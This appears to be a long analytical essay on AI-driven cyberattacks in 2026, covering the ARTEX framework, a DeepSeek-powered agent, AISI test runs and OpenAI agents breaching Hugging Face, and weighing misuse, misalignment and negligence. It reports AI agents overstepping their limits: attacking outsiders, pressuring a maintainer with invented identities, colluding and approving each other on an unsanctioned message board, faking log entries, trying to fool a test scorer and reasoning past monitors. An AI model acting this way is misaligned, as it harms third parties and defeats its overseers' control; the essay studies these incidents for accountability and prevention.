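ARTEX has a longer record of real victims. A developer put this attack framework on GitHub in July 2026, for authorised security testing according to its author. An operator types an objective in ordinary language, and ARTEX turns it into commands that several agents carry out, using whatever outside model the operator connects. The FBI issued an alert about it on 13 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that various attackers had used it since at least August, and that some intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Another attack targeted more than 2,250 customers of a cloud backup service, though reports of the alert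 differ on whether the attackers got into those accounts or only tried to sign in.

The software has more choice in some of these cases than in others. An ARTEX operator can name a bank as the target, whereas Symantec's agent was meant to search the internet for anything it could use.

### General and specific intent

The Zhuhai operator presumably wanted to break into computers. It is much less likely that the operator wanted to break into any particular one of the n8n installations, most of whose owners the operator had probably never heard of. The wish to break in somewhere is a general intent, and the wish to harm a particular victim is a specific intent. (American criminal law uses the same two terms for another distinction, whether a crime requires some further purpose beyond the forbidden act.)

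A general intent to harm is enough for misuse, even if the person doesn't choose the target. If a man fires into a crowd without caring whom he hits, nobody calls the result an accident. Since the 1980s, computer worms have spread to machines unknown to the people who wrote them, and those people are still blamed. Telling an agent to "find something vulnerable and break in" also fits Google DeepMind's definition of misuse, because it is an intentional instruction to do harm.

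An attacker's specific intent still matters for prevention, because it affects how they respond to failure. Unit 42 described the agent's targeting as indiscriminate and saw "higher intent" in the manual attacks on the Malaysian government body, where the operator refined the method, hid behind a proxy and kept coming back. The agent gave up on Langflow as soon as it looked unprofitable. An ordinary login requirement stopped its attempt on n8n, though it might only have delayed someone who wanted that particular victim. But being an uninteresting target no longer protects an organisation much. The FBI found ARTEX particularly effective against overlooked systems, such as supplier portals and poorly monitored old services.

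It is harder to say whether a general intent to attack covers each target the agent picks. Suppose an operator wants company data and tells an agent to attack whatever is vulnerable, and the agent takes down a hospital's systems. The operator wanted a break-in but may not have wanted this one, yet left the choice to the agent and gave it no reason to avoid hospitals. In legal terms, the operator intended the break-in and was probably reckless about the hospital. A single attack can therefore involve two levels of fault, and the term "misuse" captures only the intent.

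Vague instructions also make it harder to answer the second question, whether the system behaved as its operator intended. If an operator lists 30 targets, an attack on a thirty-first is unintended, but if the operator asks for anything vulnerable, almost no choice of victim can count as unintended. The accident category then covers less of what the agent does, even though the agent is no more predictable. The file server in Zhuhai still counts as unintended, since no hacker wants to publish the logs, but it harmed the operator.

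It is easier to tell whether the model "knew" what it was doing in this case than in GTG-1002. The attackers in GTG-1002 told Claude that the testing was authorised and gave it the work in small pieces. The DeepSeek agent saw most of the operation in one session. It searched the internet for strangers who ran vulnerable software, whereas a real security test has a client who has agreed to it. That makes it hard to describe the attack as a mistake in Google DeepMind's sense.

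Misalignment fits better, but it depends on the developer's intent, which is less clear here than it was with Anthropic. DeepSeek presumably did not want its model to hack strangers. But Unit 42 described the model as having minimal safety controls, and the FBI observed that the DeepSeek models ARTEX users favoured had no guardrails once a request was framed as penetration testing. When a developer does little to prevent a use, it is hard to tell whether the model acted against the developer's intent or the developer had no firm intent. The operator had also given the agent a tool for getting around a model's refusals, so the operator shares the blame for any harm done knowingly.

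### Whether removing one party would change much

A March 2026 paper on the tools that agents use called the structural risks of agents mostly theoretical. That was a reasonable view at the time. That month, Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, wrote that it did not consider 2025 a year in which AI had directly caused breaches, according to the Hindustan Times.

Google's later figures support the opposite conclusion, but only weakly. Disclosures of flaws and exploits for them nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Zero-day exploits rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August alone. Disclosures may have risen because defenders are finding more flaws, perhaps with their own AI, and one month with many exploits doesn't establish a trend. The figures also don't separate the exploits that agents wrote from those that people wrote. They are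 consistent with a structural account in which attacks are getting faster for everyone, but also with several other accounts.

Better evidence comes from cases where one party did stop cooperating. The Zhuhai operator had set up four AI coding tools with models from several companies. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that violated its policies and that, before Unit 42 shared its findings, it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. The operator could still use DeepSeek, which Unit 42 thinks the operator probably chose because it was the most permissive model available.

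ARTEX's author withdrew the software from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies, modified versions and a paid edition kept circulating. In early November researchers still found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, and the real number of installations was likely far higher, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*. Some of those panels may belong to honest testers. Even so, ARTEX remained widely available after its author had done roughly what a critic would have asked.

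Stolen access also weakens a developer's control. The developer can ban customers who break its rules, but in these cases the customer on record is a victim of the theft. Criminals break into a company's cloud account, run models at its expense and sell the surplus. Google found underground shops offering access for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). In October and early November, Amazon recorded ARTEX agents using stolen keys to pay for the search for more keys, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

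Some of the pressure involves no malice. A software maker that publishes a patch protects everyone who installs it, but also shows attackers where to look on machines that remain unpatched. The maker can hardly stop publishing patches. After the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, people posted hundreds of supposed exploits online that did not work, most of them probably written with AI. Security teams had to check them while looking for real attacks. If any one of the people posting them had held back, the teams would have saved little time.

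The answer to the third question is therefore a fairly clear no for a single operator, a single model developer or whoever builds a single attack framework. Their restraint still has some value. A Chinese-linked espionage group tried to design an attack framework with Gemini, Google's model. Google disabled the group's accounts and other assets, and it saw nothing beyond attempts to build the framework. Google also regards the cost of good models and computing power as one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI. Each developer that refuses to help attackers leaves them with options that are a little worse or more expensive. If all the leading developers refused, including those that publish their models, the effect could be considerable, but companies in rival countries would have to coordinate.

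### Who can still prevent harm

Developers are able to monitor the model in more of these attacks than one might expect. The Zhuhai operator connected to DeepSeek's own servers, so DeepSeek could have noticed the requests, as Anthropic could with GTG-1002. Unit 42 mentions no action by DeepSeek. When attackers use stolen accounts, the developer still receives the requests, but under someone else's name. Only a copy running on the attacker's own machines, or on machines the attacker has hijacked, is completely hidden from the developer. Making the developer legally liable for a modified copy would not let it see what that copy was doing.

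Prevention then depends more on whoever owns the things an agent needs: vulnerable software, reachable targets, computing power and access to a model.

Software vendors decide how safe a program is by default. The agent failed twice on 7 May because automatic login was off and forms required a password. Vendors can make such settings the default, which protects customers who never think about them. They can also be careful about how they release a fix. In the PHP case, an early copy of the corrected code and a video of an attack were public before the official patch, so attackers could compare the old and corrected code before users had a patch to install.

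Targets can install patches faster and expose fewer systems to attack. India's computer emergency team has asked organisations to fix flaws that attackers are known to be using on internet-facing systems within 12 hours where feasible. The mass campaign against PaperCut began about four days after the flaws became public, so an organisation that patched that quickly would have finished before the campaign started. The FBI's advice on ARTEX is mostly familiar: listing every application that faces the internet, restricting the controls of cloud accounts to trusted networks, and giving each program only the permissions it needs. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat team, said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers are still mostly exploiting known, unfixed problems. Old defences should therefore work against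 many of these agents if people apply them in time. Google and the FBI both found that the agents generate traffic that can set off alarms, but an alarm helps little if the attacker needs only three hours and the defender takes a day to respond.

Organisations that host computing power can see what happens on their machines even when they have no connection to the model. In a case Mandiant investigated in the second quarter of 2026, an attacker took over an organisation's cloud systems and ran a group of agents from there. Within six hours, the agents had stolen thousands of passwords and keys from other parties. The traffic came from legitimate addresses, so it would have looked fairly ordinary to the next victims. The cloud company and its customer had a better chance of noticing a burst of scanning from a system that normally did something else.

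Owners of model accounts have the most direct control over stolen access because they can cancel a key. One network of hijacked computers made millions of requests to models in about 24 hours before the stolen keys were revoked. In other cases, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day and eventually reached $1 million. A spending limit would have automatically cut off some of that use. This would have protected other people as well as the account's owner, since the stolen access could have been used to attack anyone.

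Most of these parties are victims or potential victims, and few of them did anything wrong in the ordinary sense. One reason to give someone a duty is that they can prevent harm, but only if they actually can. In October 2026 cyberattacks disabled refrigeration systems in French supermarkets. Danfoss, which makes the controllers, said that most of the affected systems were older models that no longer received patches. The Hindustan Times did not report that AI was involved, but such machines would be equally suitable targets for an agent searching for weak ones. A rule requiring the supermarkets to patch within 12 hours would achieve nothing, because there was no patch. They could disconnect or replace the controllers, and the manufacturer could support its products for longer.

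## Tests in which agents went beyond the attack they were given

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave several agents a hacking exercise on a practice network. Some of them went on to attack real people who had no part in it. Like the hackers in the earlier cases, AISI was an operator that had asked for an attack, but it had asked for one only on machines meant for the purpose. The harm its agents attempted is therefore fairly easy to separate from what it had asked for, whereas this is much harder when the operator is a criminal.

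### The runs of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, describes the task, in which each agent had to work through a simulated network on its own and find a protected piece of data. To compare a new practice network with an older one, AISI ran seven models 122 times in total, including 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' classifiers to find the limit of what the models could do.

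AISI counted an action as unsanctioned if it went beyond the scope of the test. It found 19 such actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. About one in five Mythos 5 runs included at least one unsanctioned action. The 19 actions weren't independent, since most were part of one long line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent.

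That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open source project as an indirect way to solve the exercise. Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack because it reaches victims through software they rely on. The agent invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who approves changes, to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

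Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing classifiers. AISI accepts much of this criticism. It had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people or using the internet for the attack, and an error in some prompts made the task look impossible within the scope. But some agents behaved the same way when they had all the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. Open access also explains how the agents could reach strangers, but is a weaker explanation of why they attacked them. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs, though they may have been less capable.

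### A simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI then built a harmless test for this kind of conduct. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) report running 100 invented hacking exercises five times each. Another model wrote the response to every command, so the agent never touched a real network. Most exercises began with a summary of earlier attempts that had all failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. The instructions listed the parts of the network that were in scope, which did not include the public internet.

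The researchers tracked how far each run got, from investigating an outsider's software to trying to deliver malicious code to it. The pre-release GPT-6 Astra reached the last stage in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.5 never reached it, but AISI tested that model on fewer exercises. Some runs used up their budget partway through an attack, so longer runs might have produced higher rates. AISI had again switched off the classifiers, which would probably have blocked much of this activity.

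A list of permitted targets doesn't explicitly forbid attacks on anything else. Souly and colleagues therefore took the ten exercises that had most often led Astra out of scope and added one sentence: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Complete out-of-scope attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Most of these attacks thus depended on a gap in the instructions, though the gap doesn't explain the remaining four, and a human tester would hardly have read it as permission to attack strangers.

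In the same ten exercises, before the researchers added the sentence, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82 per cent of runs. It always got the same automatic reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated the reply as approval in 44 per cent of runs, sometimes after noting that it was probably automatic.

The main weakness of the test is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, so it may have been less careful. In a later round of the same test, it stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. Its reasons were sometimes wrong, as when it once called a 64-character code fake because it had counted 63 characters. It also attacked targets that it had earlier described as likely to be real. The 29.2 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often Astra would attack real people. It is better evidence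 that Astra breaks the limits an operator sets, because the targets were out of scope whether or not they were real.

OpenAI reports from its own tests that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both this result and AISI's could be right, since AISI tested one narrow kind of behaviour in exercises written to provoke it.

### Whether Mythos 5 knew that its target was real

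Under Google DeepMind's definitions, the July attack was misalignment if the agent knew it was harming a real person and a mistake if it did not. The agent had called its targets "personas" who belonged to the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this belief in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took a summary of the agent's work from just before the attack, added information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let the model continue in a simulation.

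After about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. After sixteen additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

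Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was fictional were often bad. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every argument that the researchers judged clearly invalid supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly. They acknowledge that they know little about the training and had to rely heavily on the model's own account of its reasons.

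The distinction between a mistake and misalignment works best if a system first forms a belief and then acts on it. If the goal of finishing the task shapes the belief, the false belief is part of the misalignment. The runs with sixteen additions look like misalignment, because the model could state the harm and still went ahead. The original run is harder to classify, since the agent had less evidence that the maintainer was real. But it may well be misalignment too, in Google DeepMind's broad sense of "know".

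### The same run with a criminal operator

If a criminal had run the Mythos 5 agent against a company's network, breaking into the company would be misuse, because he asked for it. The attack on the maintainer would still be misalignment or a mistake, because he, like AISI, would not have asked for it.

One weakness of the comparison is that AISI's agents were told they were in an exercise, and Astra sometimes reasoned that some deception was acceptable in one. A criminal who stated his purpose openly might be refused, so criminals have good reason to tell a similar story, as the operators of GTG-1002 did. None of the AISI tests involved a malicious operator, so the results don't show how often an agent would go beyond the attack that such an operator gave it.

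An invented example helps show which harms the operator intended. A thief wants to steal a furniture chain's customer records and sell them. He tells an agent to copy the records from the company's servers and to leave everyone else alone, because he does not want to attract the police. He leaves the agent running unsupervised while he sleeps.

| What the agent does | Who is harmed | The thief's attitude | Category |
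|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It breaks into the company's web server | The company | He wanted this | Misuse |
| 2. Its scanning slows the online shop for several hours | The company, which loses sales | He foresaw this and did not care | Misuse |
| 3. It cannot reach the records, so it plants malicious code in a free program the company uses | The volunteer who maintains the program, and its other users | He would have forbidden this | Misalignment if the agent knew that others used the program, otherwise a mistake |
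| 4. The code also runs at a clinic and disables its booking system | The clinic and its patients | He never thought of this and would have forbidden it | Probably a mistake |
| 5. The planted code lets the agent into the right server, and it copies the records | The company and its customers | He wanted this, but not by this route | Misuse that depended on step 3 |

The fifth step is hard to classify, since the thief gets what he wanted only because the agent ignored his instructions. Unlike Claude's fabrications, which hindered GTG-1002, the unwanted behaviour here helps the crime succeed. An investigator who looked only at the stolen records would see a plain case of misuse and might never find out about the clinic.

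It can also be hard to establish what an operator would have forbidden. Once he is caught, the thief has every reason to say he would have stopped the agent, so his written instruction is better evidence than anything he says afterwards. An operator with only a general intent leaves no such evidence. If the agent had asked whether it could use the free program, and software that the thief had set up had automatically told it to use its judgement, the third step would look more like a risk he had chosen to take.

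### Punishing the operator and preventing the excess

A prosecutor could reply that the thief is responsible for every row of the table. He released an agent onto other people's computers for profit, so he is not excused because it did more than he asked. Many American states treat killings during serious crimes this way, and a robber can be guilty of murder if someone dies in the robbery, even if he didn't intend anyone to die.

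This is persuasive as a view about blame. The volunteer and the clinic did nothing to create the danger, so it seems fairer for the thief to pay for their losses than for them to do so. He might deserve less punishment for the harm to the clinic than for the theft, since the law commonly treats recklessness as less serious than intent, but he would still be to blame for both.

It is much less useful as a guide to prevention. AISI meant no harm to anyone, and its agents still attacked a stranger, so agents can go beyond the attack they were given even without a malicious operator. Imprisoning the thief would leave the same agent available to the next operator, who might be honest.

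The threat of punishment could still help a little. An operator who expects to be punished for everything his agent does has a reason to set clear limits, and in AISI's ten exercises, adding one sentence to the instructions prevented most of the complete attacks. But the thief had already told his agent to leave everyone else alone. He also already risked prison for the theft, so a somewhat longer prison term for the other harm might not have changed his plans. When an agent exceeds even clear instructions, someone has to change what it tries to do, through training, or limit what it can do, through containment.

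Järviniemi and colleagues ran the simulated exercises on eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 per cent, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did. Training could explain the drop, but the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so they may have learned to recognise the test. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, which suggests that it would attack more often where attacking was easier.

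Training an agent to respect its scope is also different from training it to refuse crimes. An agent that followed the thief's instructions perfectly would break into the web server and stop when it couldn't reach the records. The volunteer and the clinic would be safe, but the thief would have a more discreet and reliable tool for his next theft. An agent that refused to help with the theft would have prevented every harm in the table. A developer therefore has to train for both, and good results on one are weak evidence about the other.

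AISI could have prevented the incident by restricting internet access, whatever the agents' aims. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. On 21 July, a week before it caught the agents, AISI had reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, so some rule-breaking was foreseeable, though cheating in a test is very different from deceiving a stranger. Greater caution at AISI alone would have left much of the risk in place. AISI says its settings were common practice among evaluators, and OpenAI agents under test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, also in July.

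AISI has since tightened its network controls and begun introducing monitoring that can block an action during a run. It later tested GPT-6 Astra with the internet off, but a setup error still gave the model more access to the simulated network than the researchers intended, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

The thief would not take most of these precautions. That would leave containment to the developer, if the model ran on its servers, and to outsiders such as the maintainer who turned down the code. A developer can monitor the model's reasoning, but this is less reliable when the model engages in motivated reasoning. After a separate incident with its own models, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct, because the model's invalid reasoning made the actions look justified. Checking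 each action against a list of permitted targets would avoid this problem, but here the thief would write the list.

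## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, about 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on models from OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills and did not intend to attack anyone. OpenAI was both the developer of the models and the operator of the agents. California has sued OpenAI over the break-in. AISI's agents also targeted an outsider later that month, but he rejected their code.

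### What the agents were after

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI says in its technical report that it ran them without the classifiers it uses for customers because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. Most of the later trouble came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

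Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

They held these discussions on a message board that nobody at OpenAI had set up. About 1,200 agents used it and posted more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which tests advanced AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never used the board, but over 90 per cent of the 533 already active there when the attack began quickly joined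 in.

The agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours. But they expected the scoring program to also read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. So they looked for a general way to fool the scorer, and went to Hugging Face for records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked. METR concluded that this seemed to be the main motive, rather than stealing answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. METR's explanation fits the impossible tasks better, since an agent that already has the flag and has concluded that there is no proper solution has little use for an answer key. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check the agents expected, so getting round it could not have improved their scores.

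According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected passwords and keys for several of the company's systems, copied some private data into public parts of the site, and used login details that customers of other services had accidentally exposed online. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

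Nearly all of this account comes from OpenAI or from investigators who worked in its offices. METR took no payment and spent six days there, but OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR had far too much material to read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse it. METR found that this model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so this account of the agents' motives may be too charitable. The agents had also faked entries in about 7 per cent of the records, though METR found only small and obvious tests of the technique. The broad course of events is still fairly well established, because Hugging Face had reconstructed much of the intrusion from its own systems before OpenAI came forward.

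### Misalignment, on OpenAI's account

OpenAI treats the attack as a case of misalignment. It wrote that the agents had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed" and named four contributing patterns: cheating to get a better score, persisting with tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission and adopting goals from one another. It traced part of this to a training run that contributed to the research model. Complicated forms of cheating became more common during that run, and the training then reinforced them.

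Under Google DeepMind's definition, this is misalignment only if the agents knew they were doing something OpenAI did not intend. The parts of their written reasoning that OpenAI published are unusually direct evidence that many of them did. One agent noted that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked login, called this "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another stopped because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, but when a different agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, it took this as authorisation. A few refused altogether, including one that called the intrusion "clearly unethical". These refusals show that an agent could tell from the board what was going on. METR likewise found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the results to be useful to many agents, and because they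 generally tended to help their peers.

The agents' reasoning, which became public a month after the first reports, shows that they knew they were hacking. Fortune (2026) had reported in July, under the heading that the AI did not know it was hacking, that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The quote came from Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account. His remark can still be true, because an agent can know that it is hacking without intending to do damage.

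Other developers have had similar incidents. The Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* reports that Anthropic has disclosed that its models hacked three organisations during tests, and that Meta and Google have each disclosed a case. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" for giving its model internet access. "Accident" is a better word when someone has mistakenly left a supposedly closed test open, especially if the model had good reason to think that everything it could reach was part of the test.

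### Negligence, on California's

The term "misalignment" describes the agents but doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have prevented what they did. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, thinks it should have, and his office sued on 16 November 2026. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta blames an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

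The best evidence that the breach was foreseeable comes from OpenAI itself. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of a service inside OpenAI's research systems. The company repaired the service and resumed its hacking tests two days later. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI now accepts that some of them should have triggered an earlier response.

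California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" such signs. Ignoring them would be recklessness, while missing them would be negligence, and OpenAI's account suggests negligence. The company says the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although another team had noticed such activity in May. This is plausible for a large company, but a company is also responsible for whether its teams share such information.

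OpenAI can also argue that nobody could have predicted this particular attack, because it had tested the environment and the agents got out through flaws that were unknown at the time. That is a good argument about the route the agents took, but it is weaker about whether they would get out at all, since agents had already reached the internet in May. An attack on another company was harder to foresee, although in May agents in other training runs had also used exposed logins on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no link between that login use and the July attack, but a court would probably want to know how much of it OpenAI's staff had noticed by July.

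OpenAI had precautions that it did not apply during these tests. It was already using monitors that read a model's reasoning during many of its training runs, and it calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software it uses for ordinary ChatGPT customers can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. These findings reassure customers, but they also help California, because they suggest that OpenAI could have prevented the attack with tools it largely had. They may overstate this a little, because OpenAI improved its monitors after the attack, with the attack in mind, and the version it had in early July might have done worse.

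Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers' position to owning a tiger and leaving its cage unlocked. The owner is responsible if the tiger bites someone, even though he didn't want that to happen. Nelson wasn't sure that the models were comparable to a tiger in an unlocked cage. By OpenAI's own account, it had containment measures in place, but its models had escaped them twice that summer and nobody was monitoring for another escape.

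### What California is asking for

The state makes two claims, and neither requires proof that OpenAI wanted to hurt anyone. Federal hacking law, by contrast, refers repeatedly to what a person did knowingly or intentionally. One claim falls under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it kept these tests under strict control and constant oversight.

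The other claim is public nuisance, the legal term for a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. A typical example is a factory that pollutes a river, and a lawsuit usually aims to make the nuisance stop. In California's view, unsafe testing could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society. Testing itself has social value, because developers use tests like ExploitGym to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI would therefore have a strong case if the only alternative were not testing, but a weaker one if it could have learned the same things with monitors running.

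The state wants court orders changing how OpenAI works, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant per violation. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 parties not yet named. According to the complaint, OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests. Those reports don't establish that 80 attacks took place. If a court counted 80 episodes as one violation each by the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count differently, for instance by the number of people who read a misleading statement, but the orders and the surrender of profits would probably still matter more.

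OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In a statement to CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*), he described an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with "misaligned model activity" and said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office. The state disputes that OpenAI has been transparent, complaining that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

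The two sides also differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack. The state writes that OpenAI itself claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the cyberattack. OpenAI's technical report describes an alert from its own monitoring on 19 July, after which the company contacted Hugging Face. In both accounts, about a week passed between the end of the intrusion and the discovery of who had caused it. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on any of the allegations.

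### Competition between laboratories

Pusateri's reply also supports a structural reading, though he may not have meant it to. If Anthropic, Meta and Google have had similar incidents, the cause may be something they all share, and competition is an obvious candidate. A laboratory that tests more slowly and carefully than its rivals risks falling behind them.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of which went to or through OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, so even the state, which is suing OpenAI, has an interest in the industry's growth. After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training, and it reports significant costs and delays to its research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,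 has urged the whole industry to slow down, as one would expect if each company finds it costly to slow down alone.

Most of this evidence is circumstantial. Four laboratories may have had similar incidents because they train their models in similar ways, or because their models became good at hacking at about the same time. OpenAI's pause also shows that a laboratory can exercise some caution when it decides that it must. The most useful evidence would show why OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken control of part of its systems. If staff felt they had to keep up with a competitor, the case for a structural cause would be much stronger. Bonta asserts that such a culture existed but has not yet proved it.

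By Google DeepMind's stricter definition, the attack was not structural, because changing one organisation's safety controls would probably have prevented it. The same was true of the Uber crash, although competitive pressure contributed to it. Negligence and competition can therefore both explain the same incident, and Krueger expected them to occur together when he predicted that unregulated companies would deploy AI negligently.

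The choice of explanation affects the remedy. If OpenAI was unusually careless, a court order against OpenAI deals with most of the problem. If every laboratory is under the same pressure, an order against one leaves the others free to continue and may give them an advantage. A ruling for California would still put legal pressure on the others, since they could expect to be sued next.

Pusateri's argument is also awkward for OpenAI, because the more widespread a problem is, the harder it is to call unforeseeable. OpenAI has a partial defense, since the other companies disclosed their incidents after the July attack. But OpenAI itself points out that researchers have known for a decade that AI systems cheat on their tasks.

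### Comparison with the espionage campaign

Like the copies of Claude used by GTG-1002, the agents that broke into Hugging Face collected login details, tried them on one system after another, gained wider access and took data. The two cases differed mainly in who set the aim and who approved the next step.

| | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted a break-in | The human operators | No human, as far as anyone has shown |
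| Who chose the target | The operators | The agents |
| Who approved major steps | The operators | Other agents, if anyone |
| What the agents looked for | Data of intelligence value | Clues about how a test was scored |
| Who could read the instructions | The operators and Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What the target could see | Activity in its own network | Activity in its own network |

In the espionage campaign, a person could have refused to approve the next step. At Hugging Face, the agents developed something like an approval system, with messages such as "HOLD" and "GO", but the agents giving approval had the same goal as the others and no authority from OpenAI.

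Hugging Face saw that the intrusion began with a malicious dataset and then spread through its internal network. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and correctly concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But it did not know which model the agents ran on and had no access to their instructions or reasoning. It could not have known from its own records that the agents were trying to do well in a test.

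Some of the stolen data concerned tests of hacking ability. An ordinary thief would be unlikely to want it, but a foreign intelligence service or a competing laboratory might, so the data would not have shown whether the theft was deliberate. Targets of GTG-1002, whose attacks were deliberate, faced the same difficulty. A target might have seen an agent try one password after another, with no way to tell whether a spy had sent the agent or a laboratory had lost control of it.

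### Whether the defender needs to know about malice

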